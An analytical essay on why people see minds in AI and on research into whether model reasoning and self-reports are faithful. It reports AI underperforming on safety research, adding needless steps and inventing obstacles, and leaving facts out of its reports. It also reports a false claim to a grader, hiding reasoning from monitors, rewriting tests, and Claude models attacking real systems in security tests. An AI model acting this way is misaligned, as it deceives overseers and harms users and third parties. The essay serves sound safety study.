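| Asimo | 1 to 5 | 1.87 | 1.57 (mostly yes), 1.26 (mostly no) |
| R1 | 1 to 7 | 2.20 | 1.65 |

All four differences go the way the theory predicts, but most of the ratings are near the bottom of the scale. People mostly denied that these machines had minds, and denied it a little less firmly when the machines were unpredictable. The difference between the unpredictable Asimo and the one that mostly answered yes was small enough to be due to chance. The paid viewers also rated R1 somewhat higher on ordinary qualities such as efficiency, so they may have been more generous in all their ratings. The largest effect, among people in the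 scanner, came from a single question about having "a mind of its own", which people also say about a machine that doesn't do what they want.

In their last study, Waytz and colleagues tested whether seeing a mind in something satisfies the wish to understand it. Forty-two people watched short videos of a puppy, a robot, Clocky and some moving shapes. They wrote about two of these as if they were human and about the other two as objectively as possible. They felt that they understood and could predict the humanised ones slightly better, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but the researchers didn't test whether their predictions were more accurate. This is worrying for people who rely on opaque systems, because a story about what a system wants could make them more confident without making them more accurate.

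### What people believe about chatbots

Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming published an early survey of beliefs about ChatGPT in 2024. According to *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026), most participants gave ChatGPT at least some probability of being phenomenally conscious, meaning there is something it is like to be ChatGPT. People who used it more often gave higher ratings.

The phrase "at least some probability" covers both people who think there is a tiny chance and people who are convinced. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) warns that people in different states of mind can use the same words, and proposes that future surveys distinguish those states. It also says that attributing consciousness to current chatbots appears to go beyond the evidence and expert consensus.

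Later experiments tested what affects these judgements. In *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025), Kang and colleagues had people rate how conscious a chatbot seemed in passages it had written. Ratings were higher when the chatbot reflected on its own thinking or expressed its own emotions. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), researchers showed people either no video or a short one that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. People who saw the companion video attributed more mental capacities to the models, including intentions, than the other groups did.

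If people see minds because they can't follow the mechanism, teaching them about the mechanism should help. Phillips and de Visser expect that growing familiarity with how robots work may limit what people attribute to them. Waytz and colleagues cite research showing that children anthropomorphise animals freely until they learn more about them. So far the evidence on chatbots doesn't fit this well. In Kang and colleagues' study, people who knew more about language models considered consciousness more likely. That is only a correlation, and people who find chatbots impressive may be more likely to read about them. In the video experiment, which assigned people at random, the companion video clearly raised attributions, but the machine video didn't clearly lower them.

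People can also know in general how language models work without understanding why a model gave a particular answer. A user may learn that a chatbot predicts one token at a time and still have no idea why it apologised.

### Opacity or language

De Santis and Rizzi argue that chatbots' fluent language and opacity both lead people to attribute intentions to them. They describe the experience but don't measure it, so their account can't show how much each cause contributes.

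Opacity alone can't make people see a system as humanlike. A bank's neural network for scoring loan applicants may be as hard to understand as a chatbot, even for its developers, but a risk score gives an applicant little reason to wonder whether the network has feelings. Waytz and colleagues accept that a thing must first bring something humanlike to mind, or people will make sense of it in some other way.

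Language can lead people to attribute a mind to even a very simple program. In the mid-1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, which imitated a psychotherapist by matching simple patterns in what users typed, and many users credited it with understanding and empathy. A programmer could have read ELIZA's rules, but most users hadn't, so the program was opaque to them. The case therefore doesn't show that language would have had the same effect on someone who could follow the program.

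The gadget experiments don't settle the matter either, because they varied predictability, which is different from opacity. A die is unpredictable although everybody understands it, and a fridge is predictable although few owners could explain how it works. Participants learned nothing about Clocky's motors or software from either version of its description. The predictable Clocky was also the one they could program, so the experiment changed how much control they had too.

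*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* proposes varying the humanlike signs independently of what is going on in the system, to see whether people respond to the signs or to what is going on inside. Kang and colleagues' results already suggest that wording has a strong influence. A test of opacity would also have to vary what the observer knows. Researchers could show everyone the same chatbot's answers, worded plainly for some and emotionally for others, and teach half of each group enough to predict the answers. They would need to check that the teaching worked. If opacity matters, the people who learned to predict the answers should see less of a mind, whichever wording they read.

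On present evidence, language probably does more than opacity to make people think chatbots are conscious. Unpredictability seems to have a modest additional effect. It may matter more in leading people to see purposes, since people attribute bad intentions even to a machine that doesn't use language, such as a car, when it fails.

### Apes, chatbots and scheming

Researchers can make the same mistake as users. In AI safety, "scheming" means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people want. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), of the UK AI Security Institute, argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that research on scheming was repeating the errors of scientists who tried to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s.

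Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs. When Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". People took this as a new compound word, though she may just have been naming the water and then the bird. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped for similar results with another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. But when he recorded every interaction and counted the signs, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, much as people had cued the horse Clever Hans. Nim's most famous "sentence" was a string of 16 signs begging for an orange, with no grammatical structure.

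Summerfield and colleagues want claims about scheming to rest on how often a behaviour occurs, with anecdotes used only to illustrate them. In a widely repeated story, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, and lied to the worker by claiming to be blind. People who repeat it often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model.

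They also ask researchers to use control conditions and to test against a more ordinary explanation. In one experiment on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. That result can't show whether the model was hiding its abilities or following instructions. A study of models playing chess against a powerful program provides better evidence. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the state of the board in 74% of games, which is hard to explain as bad chess. But the study's definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, some of which may simply have been bad.

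A third requirement is a theory, set out in advance, of what would count as scheming. Suppose researchers tell a model both to answer as many questions as possible and to shut down, and it sometimes keeps answering, which sounds sinister. Summerfield and colleagues suggest a harmless equivalent, in which a model is told to recommend one dessert but given information that another is better. If it wavers just as much over desserts, the original result may show only how models handle conflicting instructions.

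Finally, Summerfield and colleagues want researchers to claim no more than their findings support. One paper concluded that models often know when they are being evaluated, because the models could distinguish transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of ordinary use. Summerfield and colleagues compare this conclusion to saying that an image classifier knows whether its own computer is indoors because it can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes.

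Some of the researchers behind the criticised experiments agree that controls are essential for estimating how often a model would misbehave. They see less need for controls when showing what a model *can* do, since one sufficiently sophisticated demonstration may be enough. They also defend contrived scenarios as stress tests, because a single failure, however artificial the setting, refutes a developer's claim that a model always follows its rules.

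The two sides disagree more sharply about language. Summerfield and colleagues liken a model to an actor whose cruelty on stage reveals nothing fundamental about the actor's own desires. The other side replies that the character still has beliefs and desires, and that users mostly deal with one character, the default assistant. Deception is also hard to define without mental terms, because deceiving people means trying to make them believe something the deceiver doesn't believe.

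That reply justifies using words like "wants", but not any particular claim about what a model wants. Saying that the assistant character wants to avoid shutdown is a prediction about what it will do in other scenes, and researchers have to try those scenes to test it. The demand for controls still applies, but the complaint about contrived settings has lost some force since 2025, because agents have acted against their instructions on real systems. After some of these incidents, in 2026, investigators had to infer the agents' motives.

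### Aims that observers miss

Scientists have also erred in the other direction. Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are* describes how behaviourists once studied animals through simple tasks such as pressing a lever for food, while naturalists attributed sophisticated behaviour in the wild to instinct. Neither group explained animals' behaviour in terms of beliefs or intentions, partly because they feared anthropomorphism. Researchers have since found complex cognition in apes, crows, parrots, octopuses and honey bees.

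Summerfield and colleagues accept that AI systems could come to scheme. Training can reward something slightly different from what the developers wanted, and the text that models learn from includes many examples of people plotting. Agents already set intermediate goals that nobody gave them, such as downloading a software library they need for a task.

Developers who overlook such a goal and think the failure is a random error will block that failure and expect the problem to go away. The system may then find another route to the goal, possibly one that is harder to notice.

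This is why the usual evidence of an aim is behaviour that persists despite obstacles. The coding agent that rewrote the tests so that its broken program passed may have been confused, or it may have been aiming for a pass. To test this, researchers could lock the test files and run it many more times. If it was confused, it should now repair the program or fail in various ways. If it was aiming for a pass, it should look for another trick, such as making the program detect when it is being tested. Researchers could then tell it that the test results no longer matter. If the tricks stop, that is further evidence that passing was the aim.

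Persistence can also lead people to see a purpose where there is none. A river gets around obstacles on its way to the sea, for example, but gravity is enough to explain this. A purpose is the better explanation when a system switches between methods that have little in common except their result, and no simpler explanation predicts the switch.

The simpler explanation may itself involve a purpose. Terrace explained the chimpanzee Nim's signing without attributing grammar to him, but still attributed desires to him. A chimpanzee that keeps signing until somebody hands over an orange very probably wants the orange, even though it has not composed a sentence.

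## Whether a model's account of itself matches what happens inside it

A language model, unlike a signing chimpanzee, can produce an explanation of anything it has just done. Researchers can record the activations behind an answer and check whether the model's explanation is faithful, meaning it reports the process that produced the answer. Many plausible explanations are unfaithful, but that alone doesn't make them lies.

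### Adding 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (March 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The model uses two paths that run in parallel. One estimates the sum. The other handles only the last digits, and contains a unit that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9, so the sum must end in 5. The estimate only has to narrow the answer to ten consecutive numbers, such as 88 to 97, because only one of them, 95, ends in 5.

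When asked how it got the answer to an addition problem, Claude said it had added 6 and 9, written down the 5 and carried the 1, as children learn to do at school. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from texts in which people explain theirs, but had to learn to do sums without such texts to copy. If so, nothing in that process would make the explanation match the calculation.

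The evidence for the last-digit path is good because the researchers tested it by altering it. The same unit is active when Claude completes a citation to volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960, where the year has to be 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced that unit with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

Claude's wrong account of how it adds is harmless, since both methods give 95. A wrong account matters more when a user reads the steps to decide whether to believe the answer. When Anthropic asked Claude for the square root of 0.64, Claude's chain of thought went through the square root of 64, and the researchers found that step in the activations. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. Given a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked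 backwards, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted number.

Failing to find a calculation the model claimed to do is weaker evidence of a mismatch than finding that it worked backwards from a hint. Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even on short prompts, so the model could have done the calculation without the method detecting it. When the model worked backwards, the researchers could see the hint shaping the steps that were supposed to justify the answer.

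### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers can test faithfulness without looking inside the model. In a 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the options. The hint might be a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A, or a message giving an answer obtained through unauthorised access. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought would mention it. The researchers adjusted for switches that would have happened by chance.

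Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and R1 in 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought were on average longer than the faithful ones, so the models weren't leaving out the hint for brevity. Readers tend to take length as a sign of quality, so they may trust the unfaithful ones more.

Chen and colleagues also trained models on questions where the hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned full marks. The models learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six setups they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Someone reading the reasoning would have seen arguments for wrong answers and no sign of why the model chose them.

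These rates probably don't apply to all written reasoning. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, so the chain of thought in these experiments was largely optional. In a long calculation, the model may need the text to keep track of intermediate results, and if so, the text can't leave out everything that matters. This is one reason reading chains of thought can be useful even though they are often unfaithful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitors reading the chain of thought did far better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs, and that longer chains revealed more.

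### Reasoning that models no longer need to write

This advantage may not last. An agent is "monitorable" to the extent that a monitor can catch it doing something undesirable. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that make agents monitorable were weakening. In the paper behind that warning, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

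One of these properties is that models need to write out their working on hard problems. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit for the models the institute had tested before was about six minutes. Both figures are estimates of difficulty rather than timings. Astra may therefore show no working on a 20- or 30-minute problem, where the earlier models had to show at least some.

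Models used to be bad at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes tests from early 2026 in which researchers asked models to follow rules in their chains of thought, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". Most models succeeded less than 10% of the time. GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR". It used the word, wrote that it had broken the rule, and then used the word four more times. OpenAI found this encouraging because a model that can't keep a word out of its reasoning is unlikely to be able to keep a plan out of it.

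That reassurance didn't last the year. When chains of thought ran 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions only 1.7% of the time, but GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Astra also sometimes wrote much less reasoning when researchers told it that a monitor was reading.

These figures measure only what a model can do when instructed to, and the institute does not report how often models leave things out in ordinary use. It also found that models still struggle to do this consistently over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI says the results don't mean that Astra routinely deceives users. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra produced about half as many serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. That result is less reassuring without knowing how many flags depended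 on readable reasoning, because a model with less readable reasoning could then get fewer flags without behaving any better.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) examines how OpenAI's methods of building models affect two properties, how much a model can solve without writing out its reasoning and how easily its chain of thought can be controlled. Models that are better at predicting text before any further training can solve more without writing, and some changes to the architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can make the chain of thought easier to control, and so can training on text that other models have written. The researchers call both properties imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

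The finding about reinforcement learning is hard to reconcile with the tests from early 2026, in which one common form of it made chains of thought more than ten times less controllable. The effect may depend on what the training rewards. The finding about text prediction is more worrying, because developers use the first stage of training mainly to improve text prediction, and they are unlikely to give that up to keep reasoning readable. They have more choice about architecture. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI recently let its models compute for longer before each token of the chain of thought, and that three safety researchers who have since left the company had objected that this could help models conceal their thinking.

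In one case at OpenAI, a model's written reasoning did little to explain its behavior. Researchers noticed that Astra, when working on AI safety research, was adding unnecessary steps, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. According to thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, most of the chains of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform. The researchers had to establish the pattern from Astra's behavior, by giving it matched coding tasks. It met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria when the task was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities work.

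The comparison shows that the description made a difference, but not why. Marcus Williams of OpenAI says there is no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thinks a simpler explanation is that Astra treats these tasks as suspect but avoids openly refusing them. An instruction to be careful widened the gap by half, which fits that explanation. Nobody would have had to guess at the reason if Astra's chain of thought had been faithful.

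The accounts models give of their finished work can also be incomplete. OpenAI's next models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting what they had done, according to their system card, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

### Asking a model about its own activations

If models explain arithmetic by imitating people, they may well describe their inner states the same way. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (October 2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tried to avoid this problem by inserting something into a model's activations that the model couldn't have inferred from the conversation.

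Lindsey first recorded the pattern of activations for a concept, such as text in capital letters, then added this pattern while the model was processing an unrelated conversation. Lindsey asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about. The model had to identify the concept before writing anything that could reveal it. Otherwise it might have started writing about shouting and then inferred the concept from its own text.

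Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, correctly reported injected thoughts about 20% of the time with the best settings. It almost never reported one when there wasn't one, so it was probably detecting something. But anyone who relied on its reports would have missed most of the injections.

In a second experiment, on intentions, Lindsey inserted an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into the model's answer as if the model had written it, then asked whether it had meant to. The model usually called the word an accident. If Lindsey had also inserted the concept of bread into the activations from *before* the word, the model more often accepted the word as its own and sometimes made up a reason for it. Its report therefore drew on its earlier activations, which the addition case gave little reason to expect, but the report was still wrong because Lindsey had chosen the word.

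Something similar happens when Claude says it doesn't know. Anthropic's earlier research found units that make Claude decline to answer by default, and others that suppress these when a name is familiar. Claude therefore says which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines to answer about the unknown Michael Batkin. When the researchers artificially activated the units for familiar names, Claude claimed that Batkin plays chess. The same error can occur naturally if Claude recognises a name but has learned nothing else about the person. Claude's "I don't know" therefore reflects whether the name is familiar, which usually, but not always, matches whether Claude has the answer.

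### Turning activations into text

Researchers can train a separate system to describe a model's activations instead of relying on the model's own reports, but nobody has a list of correct descriptions to train it on. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which avoids the need for one by checking whether a description contains enough information to rebuild the activations it describes.

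An NLA has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation, a long list of numbers from a chosen layer of the model, in place of a token. It then writes a few short paragraphs about the activation. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and produces a list of numbers the same length as the activation. The model under study stays frozen throughout.

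Call the original activation h, the verbaliser's text z and the reconstructor's output AR(z). Training tries to minimise the loss

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

The squared double bars mean subtracting one list from the other, squaring each difference, and adding up the squares. E means the average over many activations and the texts written about them. If an activation had only two numbers, (0.6, 0.8), and the reconstructor produced (0.8, 0.6), the squared error would be 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.

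An error of 0.08 is hard to judge by itself, because it depends on how much activations vary in the first place. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. Ignoring the text and guessing h̄ every time would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. If guessing h̄ gave a mean squared error of 0.50 and the NLA gave 0.15, the FVE would be 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70.

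Training has two stages. The first is needed because a verbaliser that starts as a plain copy of the model produces nonsense, since it has never received an activation in place of a token. The researchers had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, summarise many snippets of text, then trained the verbaliser to produce each summary from the activation at the end of its snippet, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This usually gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. In the second stage, the verbaliser writes descriptions and the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations from them. The smaller the reconstruction error, the higher the verbaliser's reward. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

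An FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of the statements in a description are true. The loss doesn't reward truth, or even readable English, so the two parts could in principle develop a private code. To look for one, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the information is mostly in the ordinary meaning of the words. The verbaliser could also lower the loss by copying the text the model had been reading. It occasionally does this, but its descriptions are too short to hold the long passages used in training.

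A description could also be accurate about something that doesn't affect the model's behaviour. The researchers tested this with the rhyme about the carrot and the rabbit. They edited the description to mention a mouse, a house and cheese instead of a rabbit, a habit and carrots, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activations. About half the time, Claude Opus 4.6 changed its rhyme to match. This suggests that the description captured something that affects the rhyme, but steering a model towards the word "mouse" might make it write "mouse" whether or not it had a plan.

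Another of their tests avoids that problem. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with background instructions indicating that even numbers would earn a reward. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA descriptions did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the difference as before, the model gave odd numbers much more often, though the edit contained no number for it to repeat. The description had evidently captured something that was influencing the choice.

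### The tool that returned 492

Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes ignored the output of its software tools. In one test, a user asked it to run code to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The background instructions stated that users couldn't see the tool's output, but also required the model to report results accurately. Opus 4.6 told the user that the answer was 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned 492.

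The tool returned one number, but the model gave the user a different one after being told that the user couldn't check. Someone who saw only the transcript might conclude that the model hid the tool's result on purpose to deceive the user.

The NLA descriptions suggested instead that the model had worked out 491 itself while reading the question and then went back to this stored answer. They also mentioned deception and an incorrect answer, but only at the token where the model gave the number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the mismatch as it answered and hadn't planned to deceive.

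They then checked with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal unit contributed to an output. Units for "ends in 91" were active while the model was reading the problem, before it called the tool. Its answer drew on both its own result and the tool's, but more on its own.

The lack of any reference to deception before the answer proves little, because NLAs miss things. In another test, they failed to show that the model suspected it was being tested, even at tokens right next to where it wrote down that suspicion. The attribution graph is better evidence because it shows where the number came from. A precomputed answer that outweighed the tool's is enough to explain why the model wrote 491.

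This doesn't fully explain why the model didn't mention that the code's result differed from its answer. Some information about the mismatch was apparently present when the model answered, and a good assistant would have added a sentence about it. The user was left with the right number but a false belief about its source, probably that the code had confirmed it. This failure of reporting would matter a great deal if the tool had been right and the model wrong.

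In a training run of Claude Mythos Preview, the same method supported the less charitable reading. The model had to complete a task without using macros, which are shortcuts that automate a series of steps. It used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it hadn't. According to the NLA descriptions, the line was meant to mislead whoever was grading the work. The line itself is further evidence of this, because it was false and had no other obvious purpose.

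### Beliefs that nobody can check directly

Anthropic has so far used NLAs mainly to find out whether models suspect they are being tested. If a model behaves well only because it suspects a test, the test is poor evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the descriptions showed signs of this suspicion in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, though the model never mentioned it. The figure was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, and under 1% for ordinary conversations that users had agreed to let Anthropic train on.

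Researchers can't directly check a measure of what a model believes against the belief itself, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that ought to affect the belief. Rewriting test questions to sound like real requests generally lowered the model's measured awareness of being tested, or left it the same. Adding a pattern of activations associated with being tested raised it, and subtracting the pattern lowered it. The measure therefore moves in the right direction, but its size means little, because the researchers count a run as aware if any one of 50 randomly chosen tokens has a description that refers to a test. With 500 tokens, the percentages would presumably be higher.

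It is also unclear what should count as awareness. One of the descriptions that counted was only that a problem was consistent with the format of SWE-bench. A model might recognise that format without believing it is being tested, just as a person might recognise a puzzle from a famous book. Summerfield and colleagues raised a similar objection to earlier research on the subject, and the experiments only partly answer it. The issue may be less pressing for newer models, because they often openly raise the possibility that they are being tested. In 96% of runs in one of the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

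NLA descriptions also contain invented claims. A description of the rabbit rhyme quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Another, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a particular source that the passage didn't mention. Anyone can catch these errors by checking the original text, but an invented claim about the model's reasoning would look just like a true one. The researchers found that claims about broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims which recurred over several tokens were more often true. They sensibly use these patterns to interpret the descriptions, but they could establish the patterns only for claims about the text, and have to assume that they also hold for claims about what the model thinks.

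Given these problems, the best test of the descriptions is whether they help somebody discover something that can be confirmed in another way. They have done so at least once. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages, and the descriptions showed that long before it replied, it was treating the user as a native speaker of the language it answered in. So the researchers looked for training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but not the answer, and found them.

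A more systematic test had modest results. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do whatever it believed would earn high scores from the models that grade answers during training, including catering to their supposed faults, and to hide this motive. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because its training data described an invented research paper claiming that those models favored recipes with chocolate. An AI auditor then had to work out the motive behind dozens of such habits. With an NLA and no access to the training data, it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% with other tools.

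Even this may slightly overstate how well the method works. The researchers read activations from a layer where earlier work had located the relevant concept, and an NLA trained on a later layer didn't reveal it. An auditor with a new model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers had also changed the marking rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, because they thought the old rules undervalued it. Still, the auditor found a motive that it had no other good way of finding, and a method that works one time in seven can be worth running many times if somebody can check its suggestions.

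### Explaining the whole network

NLAs summarise what a model represents at one point, but not how it arrived at that representation. A more ambitious aim is to explain the mechanism part by part, as in the addition case. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to understand the paths they found for a prompt of only tens of words, while current models write chains of thought thousands of words long.

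The strongest recent reason for optimism about this aim is Nick Cammarata's October 2026 estimate that most neurons in the models examined have one main meaning. Neel Nanda replied that a neuron with a clear label may still do something different in combination with others. The addition research offers some support for both views, although it studied combinations of neurons rather than single ones.

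The unit for "6 plus 9" was active in citations, tables of astronomical measurements and a spreadsheet of costs. In each case, the next number should end in 5. As Cammarata would predict, the examples look unrelated until somebody notices this pattern, much as foxes and cars looked unrelated in the image model.

But when Claude handles (4 + 5) × 3, the units for "4 + 5" push it towards writing 9, as they should when the sum is the whole problem. When the rest of the expression shows that a multiplication is still to come, the same units feed a further step that leads to 27. Their label is correct both times but doesn't tell anyone which effect they will have, which is Nanda's point.

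In December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team would no longer make fully explaining neural networks its top priority, and would concentrate on safety work that could prove useful within 18 months. Complete accounts of a model's mechanisms had proved hard to get, but translating activations into text was going well enough for Anthropic to base some of its working monitors on it. The team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

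## Establishing what a system believed and aimed at after it caused harm

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had to work out what Claude models had believed when they broke into the computers of real organisations during security tests that went wrong. Researchers usually study a model's beliefs in experiments designed for that purpose, but Anthropic had to infer them from the records of the tests. How much the models were at fault, rather than the people who set up the tests, depended on whether the models had known that their targets were real.

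### The first account

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to find a piece of secret information, the "flag", on another machine. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that provided the test environment. The prompt also set no limits on where a model could look for the flag.

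On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three incidents that the company found by reviewing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI reported a similar breach. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it before PyPI took it down. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's systems after losing contact with its assigned target, and stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

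Anthropic judged these incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model through a test. On this account, the models had done what the exercise asked while holding a false belief. The belief was arguably reasonable because security exercises often include realistic details, so a target that looks real may still be part of the exercise. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped without prompting.

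One detail in the July account already fitted this explanation badly. Mythos 5 had written early on that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real, and "NOT okay". It then dismissed this concern, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which was correct but which it took as proof that somebody had staged them.

By August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic was blaming both its operational security and its models, though it still thought the set-up of the tests had contributed to what the models did. On September 9, it published a full reassessment, for which it used four methods. It now thought the models had shown biased reasoning, meaning they interpreted evidence selectively in ways that justified what they were doing, and recklessness, meaning they kept trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.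 The company wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" when it had only Claude's own statements to go on. It had been in a hurry to disclose the incidents.

### Reading the chain of thought

Mythos 5 wrote out its reasoning between actions, so the researchers could check how it described each new sign of where it was. It treated 72% of these signs as part of the simulation and did not address whether another 27% were real or simulated. It clearly described something as evidence of the real internet in only three cases, about 1%. In one of those, it wrote that a website's defences smelled "like the REAL internet", but it had reversed that conclusion by its next action.

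The researchers then showed the same pieces of evidence, one at a time, to fresh instances of Mythos 5 without the earlier conversation. These instances classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems. The model could evidently recognise such evidence, so something about its situation during the test had kept it from doing so.

The gap between 1% and 79% overstates the bias. The researchers asked the fresh instances directly whether each item looked real, but nobody had asked the original. Anthropic had also told the original, incorrectly, that it was offline, which gave it a reason for doubt that the fresh instances lacked. But this false statement can't easily explain the whole gap. The internal research model had received the same assurance, and its gap was smaller. It described 31% of the evidence as real while deliberating about the question, compared with 66% for fresh instances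 of the same model. Mythos 5 hardly deliberated, and it never ran a systematic test of whether the internet was real.

A chain of thought can also mislead whoever reads it. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 record through a monitor, itself a Claude model, meant to catch sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because Mythos 5's remarks about a simulation led it to conclude that nobody was being harmed, much the same mistake Anthropic had made in July. When the researchers removed the chain of thought and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half. Monitors usually do better when they can read the reasoning, as OpenAI had found, and in the case of the internal research model, Anthropic's monitor depended on the model having written down the harm.

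### Asking the model afterwards

For the second method, the researchers cut off the record at various points, added a question as if someone had interrupted the test, and had the model answer it. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, as many as 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. That share fell to about 15% by its 250th action and was close to zero when it published the package.

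The evidence had not weakened, so the change looks like rationalisation. But the answers also changed after the record grew too long and the model had to continue from a condensed version of it, which happened twice during the run. After the first condensation, the model almost stopped acknowledging possible harm, and after the second, the rate of acknowledgement jumped to about 40%. Its stated beliefs seem to have depended partly on what the condensed record included.

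Its answers also depended on who it was told would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and in 27% of answers that the researchers described as private notes the operators would not see. When it conceded some risk, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it withdrew the concession and insisted that the environment was simulated. It stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, and when asked why it was proceeding, it called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1% or 2%.

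Anthropic points out that contradictory answers can't all be honest reports of a settled belief. It is less clear whether any of them reveals what Mythos 5 believed during the test, when nobody was asking about its beliefs. A question can make a model consider something it would otherwise have ignored, and the researchers found that pointed questions often got different answers from general ones. The early answers are more believable than most because Mythos 5 had raised the same worry unprompted at about that time.

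### Changing the evidence

The third method, resampling, relies less on a model's self-reports. Researchers re-run the model many times from a chosen point in the record, with one detail changed.

If Mythos 5 went ahead only because it thought the internet was simulated, evidence that the internet was real should have made it go ahead less often. The researchers returned to the point just before it committed to its plan and added such evidence, including genuine security certificates. The share of runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still took actions outside the test environment in about 45% of runs, roughly the same as before.

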